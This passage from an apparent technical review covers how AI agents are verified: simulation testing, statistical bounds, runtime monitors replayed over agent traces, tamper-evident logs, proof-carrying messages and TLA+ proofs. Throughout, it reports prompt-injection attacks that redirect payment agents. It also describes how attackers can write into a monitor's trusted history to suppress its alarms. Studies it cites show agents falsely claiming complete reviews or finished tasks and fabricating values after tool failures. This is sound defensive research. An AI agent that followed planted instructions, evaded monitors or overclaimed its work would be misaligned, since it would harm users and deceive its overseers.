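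| Firewall | 0% (0–0%) | 0% (0–0%) |

The medians are close, but a developer needs to know whether a particular simulation predicts a particular flaw. For the DNS resolver, Li and colleagues compared 115 pairs of a language model and an attack. The attack usually worked against the program in 17 pairs, and the simulation had also failed to resist it in 14 of those (82%). The program was safe in the other 98 pairs, and the simulation had raised a false alarm in only four of them.

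The 82% may not hold for other flaws. All 14 language models that produced DNS programs left out the same defense, in which the resolver randomizes the capital letters in each name it looks up and rejects any answer that doesn't repeat the pattern. This omission probably accounts for most of the 17 flaws. The simulations tended to leave the defense out too, because both modes used the same specification, which didn't include it. Lack of knowledge didn't cause the omission, since 13 of the 14 models named the defense when Li and colleagues asked which checks a resolver needs. Adding it to the specification cut the attack's success rate against the programs from 100% to 34%.

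The simulations were misleading about a rule that the specification did contain. A resolver stores answers for reuse and should cap the storage time, whatever time the answer specifies. Seven language models wrote programs without the cap, although six of them had applied it in every simulated run. Simulations also failed where programs succeeded. In conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a forged answer with the wrong identification number, even though its own notes, supplied again with the forgery, listed the right one. Its program resisted the same attack because a line of code compared the numbers on every message.

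Developers can therefore use simulation to decide where to look first, but they still have to attack the real program. Simulation was also more expensive for DNS, where testing one language model at the strongest setting cost a median of $8.37 in conversation, compared with $2.92 for three programs. The buying agent, by contrast, is still a language model when the system is in use, so a lapse like Haiku's would be a real failure of the system and not a defect of the simulation.

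### Inputs that someone chooses

Li and colleagues took their attacks from documented classes and did not search for new ones, so a language model that resisted them could still fail on a variant. The 3/n limit cannot rule out such a failure either, however many runs there are, because it applies to an average. Let p(x) be the probability that the system breaks the rule on input x. Random simulation estimates the average of p(x) over the simulated inputs, but an attacker looks for an x that makes p(x) as large as possible. The average can be low even if p(x) = 1 for some inputs.

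For example, suppose a particular sentence in an invoice always makes the buying agent raise the amount, and only one ordinary invoice in a billion contains it. Even 30 million random runs would probably all be clean. But an attacker who finds the sentence can put it in every invoice they send, and the violation rate for those invoices would be 100%.

Developers should add attacks to the simulation because doing so helps them find faults. But the limit then covers only attacks drawn at random from their collection. Replaying recorded attacks has the same restriction, since a new attacker can write something that isn't in the recording.

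Searching for failures imitates an attacker better than random sampling does, so it is more likely to find the dangerous sentence. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) treats testing as a search with a fixed budget, which tries small changes to the inputs and faults in the surrounding services until a run breaks a rule. The paper describes the method but reports no experiments. If such a search finds nothing, the 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the search did not draw its inputs at random. A proof doesn't rely on sampling, because it states what an attacker can do and covers every input within those powers.

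### A simulated evacuation agent

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on an agent that plans military medical evacuations. ("V&V" stands for verification and validation.) In one attack, an aircraft receives a protective medical marking, and a later note in its cargo list mentions ammunition. The aircraft then crosses the front line, where it may not carry ammunition under that marking. Each tool call looks acceptable on its own. To refuse the crossing, a gate needs the aircraft's location, the history of earlier events and the content of the note.

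Kekatos and colleagues turn every message, tool call and result into an event with the same typed fields: time, actor, event type, tool, arguments and content labels. Separate monitors for location, order and text read the same stream of events. If a call makes several facts true, they share a timestamp. Otherwise, a call that produced five facts would take up five time steps and shift every deadline. A gate tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and lets it through only if the result breaks no rule.

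In its stricter setting, the gate blocked all nine handwritten attacks. With so few attacks, the 95% interval for the miss rate still reaches 29.9%, so Kekatos and colleagues generated 400 more runs from seven families of scenarios, randomly varying the distances, timing, available data channels and wording of records. In these runs, the gate missed no attack and refused no harmless run. Monitors that checked only one aspect each missed at least 71% of the attacks, and the best pair of monitors missed 27.7%.

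The reported upper limits are 1.8% for missed attacks and 2.0% for false alarms, well above the 0.75% in the table for 400 clean runs. The main reason is that each limit is based on only part of the sample. The published intervals imply about 210 attack runs, which could show missed attacks, and 190 harmless runs, which could show false alarms. The intervals are also two-sided, which makes them somewhat wider; the formula above would give 1.4% for 210 runs. Another 400 runs in a military supply setting had the same results, but Kekatos and colleagues built those scenarios as twins of the first set and say they don't double the sample.

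No language model took part in these generated runs, so the limits describe the gate, not an agent. In a separate test with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, an injected instruction led to a forbidden outcome in 6 of 12 runs without the gate and in none of 12 with it. The confidence interval for the rate with the gate extends up to 24.2%. Kekatos and colleagues also ran 400 missions with a scripted planner that didn't know the data-sharing rules. The gate cut violations from 77% to zero, but deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. In the failed missions, the planner couldn't reach any permitted facility.

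There are two arguments for starting in simulation. First, the gate reads only typed events, so developers can replace the scripted planner with a language model, and later with a live system, without rewriting the rules. Second, they can try an action in the simulated world, examine the result and undo it. In real use, the gate would still need a copy of the world, and its decisions would be only as reliable as that copy was accurate.

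The generated runs also exposed a bug that had not appeared in the handwritten ones. The gate refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent obtained permission before opening a data channel, because two parts of the program looked up the permission under different names.

However, Kekatos and colleagues found other faults only after the rest of the evaluation was complete. Three tools could place a medical record somewhere without triggering the location check, and the agent could grant itself the authority to release a record. Random variation within the seven families had not revealed either fault. The researchers found them by auditing the tools, changing the order of actions and watching a live agent run into one of them. They then fixed the faults and ran everything again.

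### Probabilities estimated from traces

Statistical model checking extends the same sampling idea to systems that sometimes fail. A program runs the simulation repeatedly, checks each trace against a property and estimates the probability that the property holds. The developers choose the precision. To be within a margin ε of the true probability, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

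n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. With δ = 0.05, that means 185 runs for a margin of ten percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of one.

Language models make such runs slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies the method to a simulated population in which a language model controls one agent. It estimates the share of "happy" agents at each of 60 steps, with an interval no wider than 0.1 at 95% confidence. Twenty simulations were enough because this share varied little between runs. They took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Checking for a rare violation would take far more runs. At the same speed, the 29,956 clean runs in the table would take about 155 days on one machine.

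Other monitors use traces to build a model of the agent and then calculate what is likely to happen next. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) applies this to an agent that repairs software. The developer defines a set of states, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and the monitor counts how often each action leads from one state to another. It turns the counts into probabilities and passes the resulting model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which can calculate, for example, the highest probability of reaching a successful fix. The calculation is exact for the learned model, but how accurately that model describes the agent depends on the counts and the chosen states. Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept.

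*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar monitor on a simulated household agent. The monitor's states combine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From 30 traces per task, the monitor estimates the probabilities of moving between states. During a run, it calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and steps in if this falls below a threshold.

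| Household agent | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent at the same threshold | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate test on a driving system without a language model, the monitor raised false alarms on none of the safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7.

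The drop in unsafe runs was measured, but the probabilities behind it have no formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 traces for both the driving and the household models. They calculate that the driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 traces for a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. The household models would need between 530 and 100,000 for a stronger guarantee.

The estimated probabilities also depend on how the monitor treats transitions that never occurred in the traces. For the household agent, it adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition. If a state with three possible successors appeared 184 times and never led to one of them, that transition gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. For driving, this correction would have required an impractical number of traces, so Wang and colleagues used the plain frequencies. A transition that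 never occurred then gets a probability of zero, which the 3/n rule shows is unjustified.

More traces would not fix a poor choice of states. The calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. In the payment system, a state called "invoice received" would combine invoices with and without hidden instructions. If one invoice in 100 has a hidden instruction, and half of those lead to a wrong payment, the monitor would predict a 0.5% risk for every invoice. That figure would be correct on average, but the risk for an invoice with a hidden instruction is 50%.

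## What the message record leaves out

A monitor checks only the message record, so its verdict can be wrong about what happened even when the monitor works perfectly. In the payment example, the user may approve a payment by telephone, which leaves no event in the log. Better logging helps with missing events like this. The payments agent may also report a payment that the bank refused, and a record that the agents cannot write to helps with such false entries. Finally, the buying agent may insult a supplier in a well-formed message, which a rule about payees and amounts cannot detect. Catching harmful wording requires a check that can interpret language.

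### Events missing from the log

Suppose the firm's log server sometimes drops events. If it drops the approval at line 1, the monitor raises a false alarm about an approved payment. If it drops line 4 of the attacked run, the monitor misses the $1,200 payment. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, show how a monitor can avoid the false alarms. The developers specify which events may be missing. The monitor tracks every state the system could be in, and reports a violation only if every way of filling the gaps breaks the rule. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that this monitor never raises a false alarm, and that no other monitor with the same guarantee catches more violations.

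One example is a program that reads through a list and must not change the list and then read the next item. If the log shows two lost events, then a change, then a read, the program broke the rule whatever the lost events were. If the log ends with a change and one lost event, the monitor cannot determine whether the program broke the rule, because the lost event may have been a read.

Some lost events make the payment rule much harder to check than others. If only payments can go missing, every violation the monitor reports is real, but a log with no violations is weaker evidence that the rule was followed. If approvals can go missing, the monitor can't safely report any violation, because the lost event may have been the approval. If the log also records how many events were lost, and the count shows that none were lost before line 4, the monitor can still report the payment as a violation.

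Other researchers have studied different kinds of damage to the record. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, built a monitor for messages that arrive late, in the wrong order or never. It uses a third truth value for anything not yet known. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it would still be correct had the trace been altered in a given way. They show that a verdict that stays correct after one such alteration stays correct after any number of them. For example, a repeated log entry cannot affect the verdict on Paid ⊆ Approved, because repeating an element does not change a set.

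All of these methods require some knowledge of how the record can go wrong. They don't help if the payments agent can reach the bank through a second tool that nobody thought to log.

### Five rules replayed over recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much a monitor can do with the records that researchers already publish. (This is a separate study from the one on medical evacuations.) They used three collections:

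- *AgentDojo* (2024) is a test environment with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, in which agents meet hostile instructions hidden in the data they read. Its published runs include each tool call and a label for whether the attack succeeded.
- STAC contains 483 attacks assembled from tool calls that each look harmless.
- R-Judge, which Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, built to test whether language models notice danger, contains about 570 agent records that people labeled safe or unsafe.

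The study used recorded tool calls and ran no agents. A script classified each call by keywords in the tool's name, such as "delete" or "transfer". MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, then checked the STAC events against five rules, and the researchers' own scripts applied the same rules to the other two collections. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting or canceling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

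Kekatos and colleagues wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to every payee or every file, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. The rule for deletions is:

for every action a, at all times: destructive(a) → once approved(a)

Here "once" means "now or at some earlier time".

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
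| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. Across the 22 models with published runs, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

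These rates are weak evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. Without them, the rule "flag a deletion without an earlier approval" flags every deletion. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple keyword filter would have reached the same verdicts. The results therefore depend mostly on how often ordinary work involves risky types of action. In the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks, but also 19 of 24 benign runs, because people ask a banking agent to move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

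The approvals are missing because AgentDojo gives the user no chance to approve anything. Each run has one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone. In a benign run, that message is a kind of permission. A user who asks the agent to pay a bill has agreed to the payment, but the monitor raises an alarm because it finds no event of type "approval".

STAC's runs have several user turns, but only 3 of its 483 attacks contain clear permission from the user before the harmful step. In one attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted an entry. The rule counted the agent's own call as approval and missed the attack, which shows that a tool name is a weak substitute for the user's permission.

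Kekatos and colleagues found a better record in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before such a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to test whether the five rules would catch any. A useful test set would need to include both attacks and explicit user permission.

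The paper also reports that an alarm came before the harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and presents this as time to intervene. This probably overstates the opportunity, because the rules flag every risky type of action and the early alarm may have concerned a harmless email that the user had asked for. A gate would then have stopped the attack only by also stopping legitimate work.

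### Where the payee came from

A more precise rule can use what the record does contain. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that consist of the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier that appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The last call looks equally ordinary in both, so the monitor has to check where the payee came from:

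for every payee p, at all times: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

A similar rule for office tasks flags an email only if the recipient has not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
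| Office | any unapproved sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office | email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the narrower rule removed 5 of 11 false alarms and about 53 of 456 correct ones. This is a favorable tradeoff, but the evidence comes from only 25 benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs from many language models and found that the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. It added none, but it could not have, because it flags only runs that the broader rule also flags. The tiny p-value they report for the difference is therefore less informative than the finding that the rule removed a much larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones.

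The remaining false alarms would be hard to remove with this kind of rule. A first payment to a genuine new supplier and a first payment to a thief both go to an unknown payee. To distinguish them, the monitor needs a record of the user approving that payee.

### What three agreeing engines establish

For STAC, Kekatos and colleagues repeated the check with two more monitoring engines, VeriMon and DejaVu. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof. Other researchers developed DejaVu, which uses a different method. All three engines reported the same 347 violations, so a bug in MonPoly is very unlikely to explain that number.

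All three engines read the same log, produced by one script. If the script gives an event the wrong type, every engine will give the same wrong answer. For AgentDojo, the list of approval keywords originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "slack". As a result, 595 calls that invited people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals and silenced every later alarm in the same run. The script also misclassified some read-only lookups as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

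Even the corrected script gave the right type to only 47 of the 54 tools that the researchers had labeled by hand. With other reasonable ways of assigning types, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. How types are assigned therefore creates more uncertainty than the choice of engine, since the engines never disagreed.

Agreement also doesn't show that the alarms are useful. STAC contains only attacks, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%.

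### Harm in the wording

The five rules did worst on R-Judge, where they flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records are harmful because of their content, such as private information or bad advice, which a rule about types of action can't detect. For example, the monitor can flag the sending of a message, but it can't distinguish a message containing a false medical claim from a harmless one. They estimate that about 29% of the STAC attacks are also harmful because of their content.

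Their explanation for R-Judge is only partly convincing. According to Yuan and colleagues, 414 of the original 569 records involve instructions that an attacker planted in the data. About 300 records are unsafe, so even if all 155 of the other records were unsafe, at least 145 unsafe ones would involve planted instructions. In one example, a note contains an instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's front door. That harm is visible in the record, because the agent grants access to someone the user never named. A keyword rule could easily miss it, since the published list includes "grant" as a sign of approval. Some of the failures on R-Judge therefore probably come from these five rules, and better rules could catch more unsafe records.

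Other cases depend on meaning. Yuan and colleagues describe a user who is leaving home and asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices. The agent turns off everything, including the security cameras. Each call turns off an electrical device, as the user asked. Detecting the mistake requires knowing what a security camera is for and guessing what the user wanted.

Language models can make such judgments, but not reliably. Of the 11 that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2024, only GPT-4o clearly beat random guessing. On the records with planted instructions, it flagged 91.5% of the unsafe ones but also 58% of the safe ones. Newer models may well do better.

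### History that outsiders can write

The payee rule relies on the monitor's record of earlier events, so an attacker who can add to that record can make the rule fail even though the monitor evaluates it correctly. Kekatos and colleagues found that outsiders could suppress nearly all of the rule's correct alarms by writing text into the history the monitor trusted. They then tied each trusted value to a lookup the agent had actually made, so that a payee counted as known only if such a lookup had returned it. This removed the weakness they had tested, but it would not help if an attacker controlled the account service that answers the lookups.

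The sound and unsound versions of the rule gave identical results on clean runs, each flagging 403 of 576 successful banking attacks and 6 of 25 benign runs. The original attacks could not reveal the difference either, because they targeted the agent and did not alter the monitor's record. Developers who evaluate a monitor therefore need to attack its record as well as the agent.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools that record what agents do, found that the descriptions of the systems it reviewed mention no signatures or other protection against later changes. Without such protection, anyone who relies on a trace has to trust whoever stores it not to alter it.

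### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event should have twelve fields. They are listed below with possible values for the payment to Alder Paper.

| What the monitor needs to know | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened, and in which session | timestamp, session_id | 10:02, session 17 |
| Who did what | actor, tool, action | payments agent, bank tool, pay |
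| What it affected | object, recipient | the $120 invoice, Alder Paper |
| Who allowed it | approval_id | the number of the user's approval |
| Where the information came from | source, trust_domain | the bank's reply, a trusted system |
| What changed | state_before, state_after | the account balance before and after |

Most of these fields are missing from the three collections. None has real timestamps or a structured record of the system's state, and only 38.8% of AgentDojo runs identify a recipient. The software that runs the agents already has most of this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it should take little extra work.

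The extra fields would allow rules that the existing records can't support. An approval number, for example, would let the firm catch the double payment to Alder Paper. Timestamps would allow rules about how old an approval can be. Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar rule, that consent to share data expires after 24 hours, on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly accepted a transfer 12 hours after consent and flagged the same transfer after 48 hours. This test shows that the logic can express the rule, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would break it.

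However, an approval field is useless if the user never gets a chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo. If the payments agent can enter any approval number, the field shows only that the agent claimed to have approval.

### Agents that report their own success

Agents often misreport their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 recent language models to review collections of files. A program checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent had skipped at least one file. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it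 didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% of the 774 reports were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

In that experiment the tool calls were an accurate record, and only the report was false. The report would mislead another agent that receives only the report, but not a monitor that reads the calls.

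Some false reports begin when a tool fails without signaling the failure. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents then made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions. When the tool clearly signaled its failure, agents reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to the instructions to name a failure state the agent could report cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold.

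Asking a second language model to read the record is a poor safeguard. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs in which a database showed what had happened. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer the task was done. Advani then asked five language models, with several different prompts, to tell such runs from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. They tended to believe agents that sounded confident.

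False claims of success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checking reduces false claims, but doesn't prove it, because the telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

### Messages that carry evidence

*PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages; Ghosh, 2026) applies independent checking to messages between agents. Suppose one agent asks another for a $120 refund and adds that Alice approved it. An ordinary digital signature shows who sent the message, but an agent can sign a false claim. In PCM, the message also carries records that the sending agent could not have written.

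The system works as follows:

1. Each tool call goes through a separate program called the signer, which holds all the keys and records the call in a log. The agent can't write to the log.
2. For calls that matter, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the log marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message.
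4. The receiver checks the signatures and records, without having to contact the signer.

The log uses a Merkle tree to make tampering detectable. The signer computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every record, keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash is left, and signs it. Changing any record would change that last hash. To prove that a record is in a log of n records, the message needs to include only about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million records.

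The receiver gives each claim one of three results. A claim is "proven" if a record from someone other than the agent supports it. It is "unproven" if the evidence is missing, inconclusive, or only the agent's own report. It is "failed" if it is malformed, its evidence fails verification, or the records do not support it. PCM covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a particular internet host, and that it wrote a particular file.

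Approvals need extra care because an agent chooses the names of its own calls. It could name a harmless call "refund approved", get Alice to approve that call, and then cite her approval. PCM therefore requires three linked records of what the agent proposed, what the signer asked Alice, and what she answered. The receiver can also require that the approval covers the current request. In the payment example, the user's approval of $120 would then not count as evidence for a payment of $1,200, and the statement that "the user has agreed to $1,200" would be unproven.

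A person can also approve a range of requests in advance, such as refunds of up to $200 on one order. The agent may pass this permission on, but only in a form that allows the same requests or fewer:

requests allowed by the new permission ⊆ requests allowed by the old one.

The signer checks this when it issues the new permission, and the receiver checks it again.

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages from runs in which the tests, file changes and approvals had really taken place. Of these, 712 contained lies, of 16 kinds in total. For comparison, Ghosh wrote simplified versions of the checks that existing protocols make possible.

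| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Sender's web signature, with protection against repeated messages | 682 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment authorization (AP2) | 504 |
| All three of these checks together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the other lies and marked 76 unproven. All 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report were marked unproven. Two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages.

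The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other protocols, which were designed for different purposes. AP2, for instance, carries no evidence about software tests. Ghosh also chose the kinds of lies and used the benchmark to improve PCM. The first version accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then corrected the faults behind 13 of them, added 47 messages to test the corrections, and reran the benchmark. The final rate of 1.4% therefore applies to these kinds of lies and is little guide to how PCM would handle lies that nobody has yet thought of.

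PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, but it proved 76 of 78, or 97%. In both failures, the agent had reached a web server, which responded that the page didn't exist. The log recorded only that the call had failed, so the receiver rejected the true claims.

Ghosh also proves mathematically that an agent's own reports can never make a claim "proven". The proof assumes that PCM's trusted base, which includes the cryptography, the signer and the programs that run the tools, is secure and trustworthy. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records. PCM also does not assess the quality of the evidence. For example, a test command may finish successfully without testing anything important.

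All ten accepted lies used evidence that was true but out of date. In five cases, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited an old version of a file. The sender chooses which records to attach, so the evidence can show that something happened but not that nothing has happened since. A receiver can refuse old evidence, but a recent record may also be out of date. For a later version, Ghosh proposes that the sender attach every record from the cited call until the message is sent, linked so that none can be left out. The receiver would then see the later failure, and each extra record would add about one kilobyte.

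## What a proof covers

Because a model usually has infinitely many runs, a prover reasons about single steps rather than whole runs. If a condition holds at the start and no step can break it, the condition holds throughout every run.

### The induction rule

TLA+, a widely used language for describing systems mathematically, expresses a model mainly through two formulas. Init describes the starting states, and Next describes every step the system can take. To prove that a rule P always holds, someone has to find a condition Inv that meets three requirements, which Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, sets out:

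- Init ⇒ Inv: the condition holds in every starting state.
- Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′: if the condition holds before a step, it also holds after the step. The prime marks the state after the step.
- Inv ⇒ P: wherever the condition holds, the rule holds too.

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, including steps from states that satisfy the condition but that the system can never reach. A rule can therefore hold in every run and still not be inductive.

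### A queue between approval and payment

In the payment model so far, the payments agent checks Approved at the moment of payment, and Paid ⊆ Approved is inductive by itself. Suppose the firm now adds a queue. The payments agent checks each request when it arrives, puts approved pairs in the queue, and later pays whatever the queue contains without checking again. The sets Approved, Queue and Paid all start empty, and there are three kinds of step:

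- Approve: the user approves any pair, which joins Approved.
- Enqueue: the payments agent adds a pair to Queue, provided the pair is in Approved.
- Pay: the payments agent moves a pair from Queue to Paid.

The rule Paid ⊆ Approved is still true in every run, because only approved pairs enter the queue. But a proof that uses this rule alone as Inv fails at the "pay" step. The prover has to consider every state in which Paid ⊆ Approved holds, and this is one of them:

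| | Approved | Queue | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | empty | (Alder Paper, $1,200) | empty |
| After the step | empty | empty | (Alder Paper, $1,200) |

The rule holds before the step, because Paid is empty, but the step breaks it. No run of the model reaches the state in the upper row, because the pair could not have entered the queue without approval. If the program follows the model, no monitored run will contain that state either, so the developers could not learn why the proof fails from clean logs, however many they collected.

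The proof needs the fact that makes the state impossible, Queue ⊆ Approved. With Inv defined as "Paid ⊆ Approved and Queue ⊆ Approved", every case goes through:

| Case | Why Queue ⊆ Approved holds afterwards | Why Paid ⊆ Approved holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Queue is empty | Paid is empty |
| Approve | Approved only grows | Approved only grows |
| Enqueue | the new pair is already in Approved | Paid does not change |
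| Pay | Queue only shrinks | the pair came from Queue, so it is in Approved |

The four cases cover any number of payees and amounts and runs of any length.

With six possible pairs, we can count the states that the extra condition excludes. Each pair is either in or out of each of the three sets, which gives eight combinations. Six of them satisfy Paid ⊆ Approved, so the rule holds in 6⁶ = 46,656 of the model's states. The system can reach only 5⁶ = 15,625 of these. The stronger condition holds in exactly those 15,625 states, but an inductive invariant may also hold in unreachable states, as long as no step leads from them to a state where it fails.

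A failed proof can also reveal a real fault. Suppose the firm lets users withdraw their approval of any pair that the agent has not yet paid. If the user approves $1,200 for Alder Paper, the agent enqueues the pair, and the user then withdraws approval, the system now reaches the state that broke the first proof. The next step pays an invoice without approval. The proof with the stronger invariant also fails, at the "withdraw" step, because withdrawal leaves a pair in Queue that is no longer in Approved. The firm could fix this by making withdrawal remove the pair from Queue as well.

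### Model checkers and provers

When a proof fails, the developers have to find out whether any run leads to the bad state. A model checker can check this for a small model. It starts from Init, follows every possible step, and stops when it finds a violation or has no new states left. For the system with withdrawals, it would return the run "approve, enqueue, withdraw, pay".

| | Model checker | Prover |
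|---|---|---|
| What a positive result covers | every run of the model within the chosen sizes | every run of the model, often at any size |
| What the user has to supply | the sizes | usually an inductive invariant and a proof |
| What happens if the rule is false | it returns a run that breaks the rule | some step of the proof fails, without showing whether the rule is false |

The chosen sizes matter because the number of states grows quickly as pairs are added. The queue model has 15,625 reachable states with six pairs, about 10 million with ten, and about 95 trillion with twenty. Symbolic model checkers reduce the problem by using a formula to represent many states at once, but most still work within some limit. The length of the proof by cases does not depend on the number of pairs.

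A size limit in model checking can hide a real error. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a TLA+ specification of MongoDB's distributed transactions. Each transaction should read from a single consistent snapshot of the data, but the specification allowed a transaction to start at two routers with different timestamps and so read two snapshots. The existing model-checking setup had only one router, so it could not find the error. An AI agent found it while the researchers were preparing the specification for a proof benchmark, and the maintainers have corrected it.

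TLA+ has tools of both kinds. TLC explores the reachable states of a finite model one by one. Apalache translates the question into logical formulas for a solver, usually for runs up to a set length. The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) checks proofs that the user writes in steps. It breaks each step into small claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to other proving programs. These programs belong to the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Isabelle is the most trusted of them. To reduce the risk from errors in the others, the designers of TLAPS want those programs to produce detailed proofs that Isabelle can check. When *TLA Proofs* (2016) described the system, only one of them did.

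People often use the tools together, because a model checker can refute a bad invariant before anyone spends days trying to prove it. If TLC starts from Init, it tests whether a condition holds in reachable states. To test whether the condition is inductive, TLC has to start from every state where the condition holds and take one step. In the queue example with Paid ⊆ Approved, a search from Init finds no violation, but a search from all 46,656 states finds the unapproved payment after one step.

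A proof can also cover "eventually" rules, which a monitor can't refute. *TLAPS-Bench* includes FLASH, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent between processors. Eight of its fifteen properties require that a message eventually arrives or a request eventually finishes. AI agents proved all eight using the fairness assumption that an action that remains possible will eventually happen. A similar proof for the queue would have to assume that the payments agent doesn't ignore a waiting payment forever.

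### AI agents that write proofs

Finding a suitable invariant used to require an expert. *TLAPS-Bench* measures how well AI agents can do it. Cheng and colleagues collected 265 properties from 95 TLA+ specifications, many of them for widely used systems. The agent receives the model and the property but no hints about the invariant, and it can run TLC, Apalache and TLAPS without limit. To succeed, it must produce either a proof that TLAPS accepts or a run that violates the property.

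In their main evaluation, Cheng and colleagues tested each language model on 70 properties from 12 specifications, with three independent attempts per property. A property counts as proved if at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows the results at the highest reasoning effort, with the cost of all three attempts.

| Language model | Properties proved, out of 70 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
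| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 (44.3%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 (42.9%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 (21.4%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 (10.0%) | $31 |

The 70 properties are the harder part of the collection because the researchers had retired most of the others after agents proved them. Some of the agents' proofs are useful in themselves. For example, they proved properties of several databases' logging protocols that engineers had model-checked heavily but never proved.

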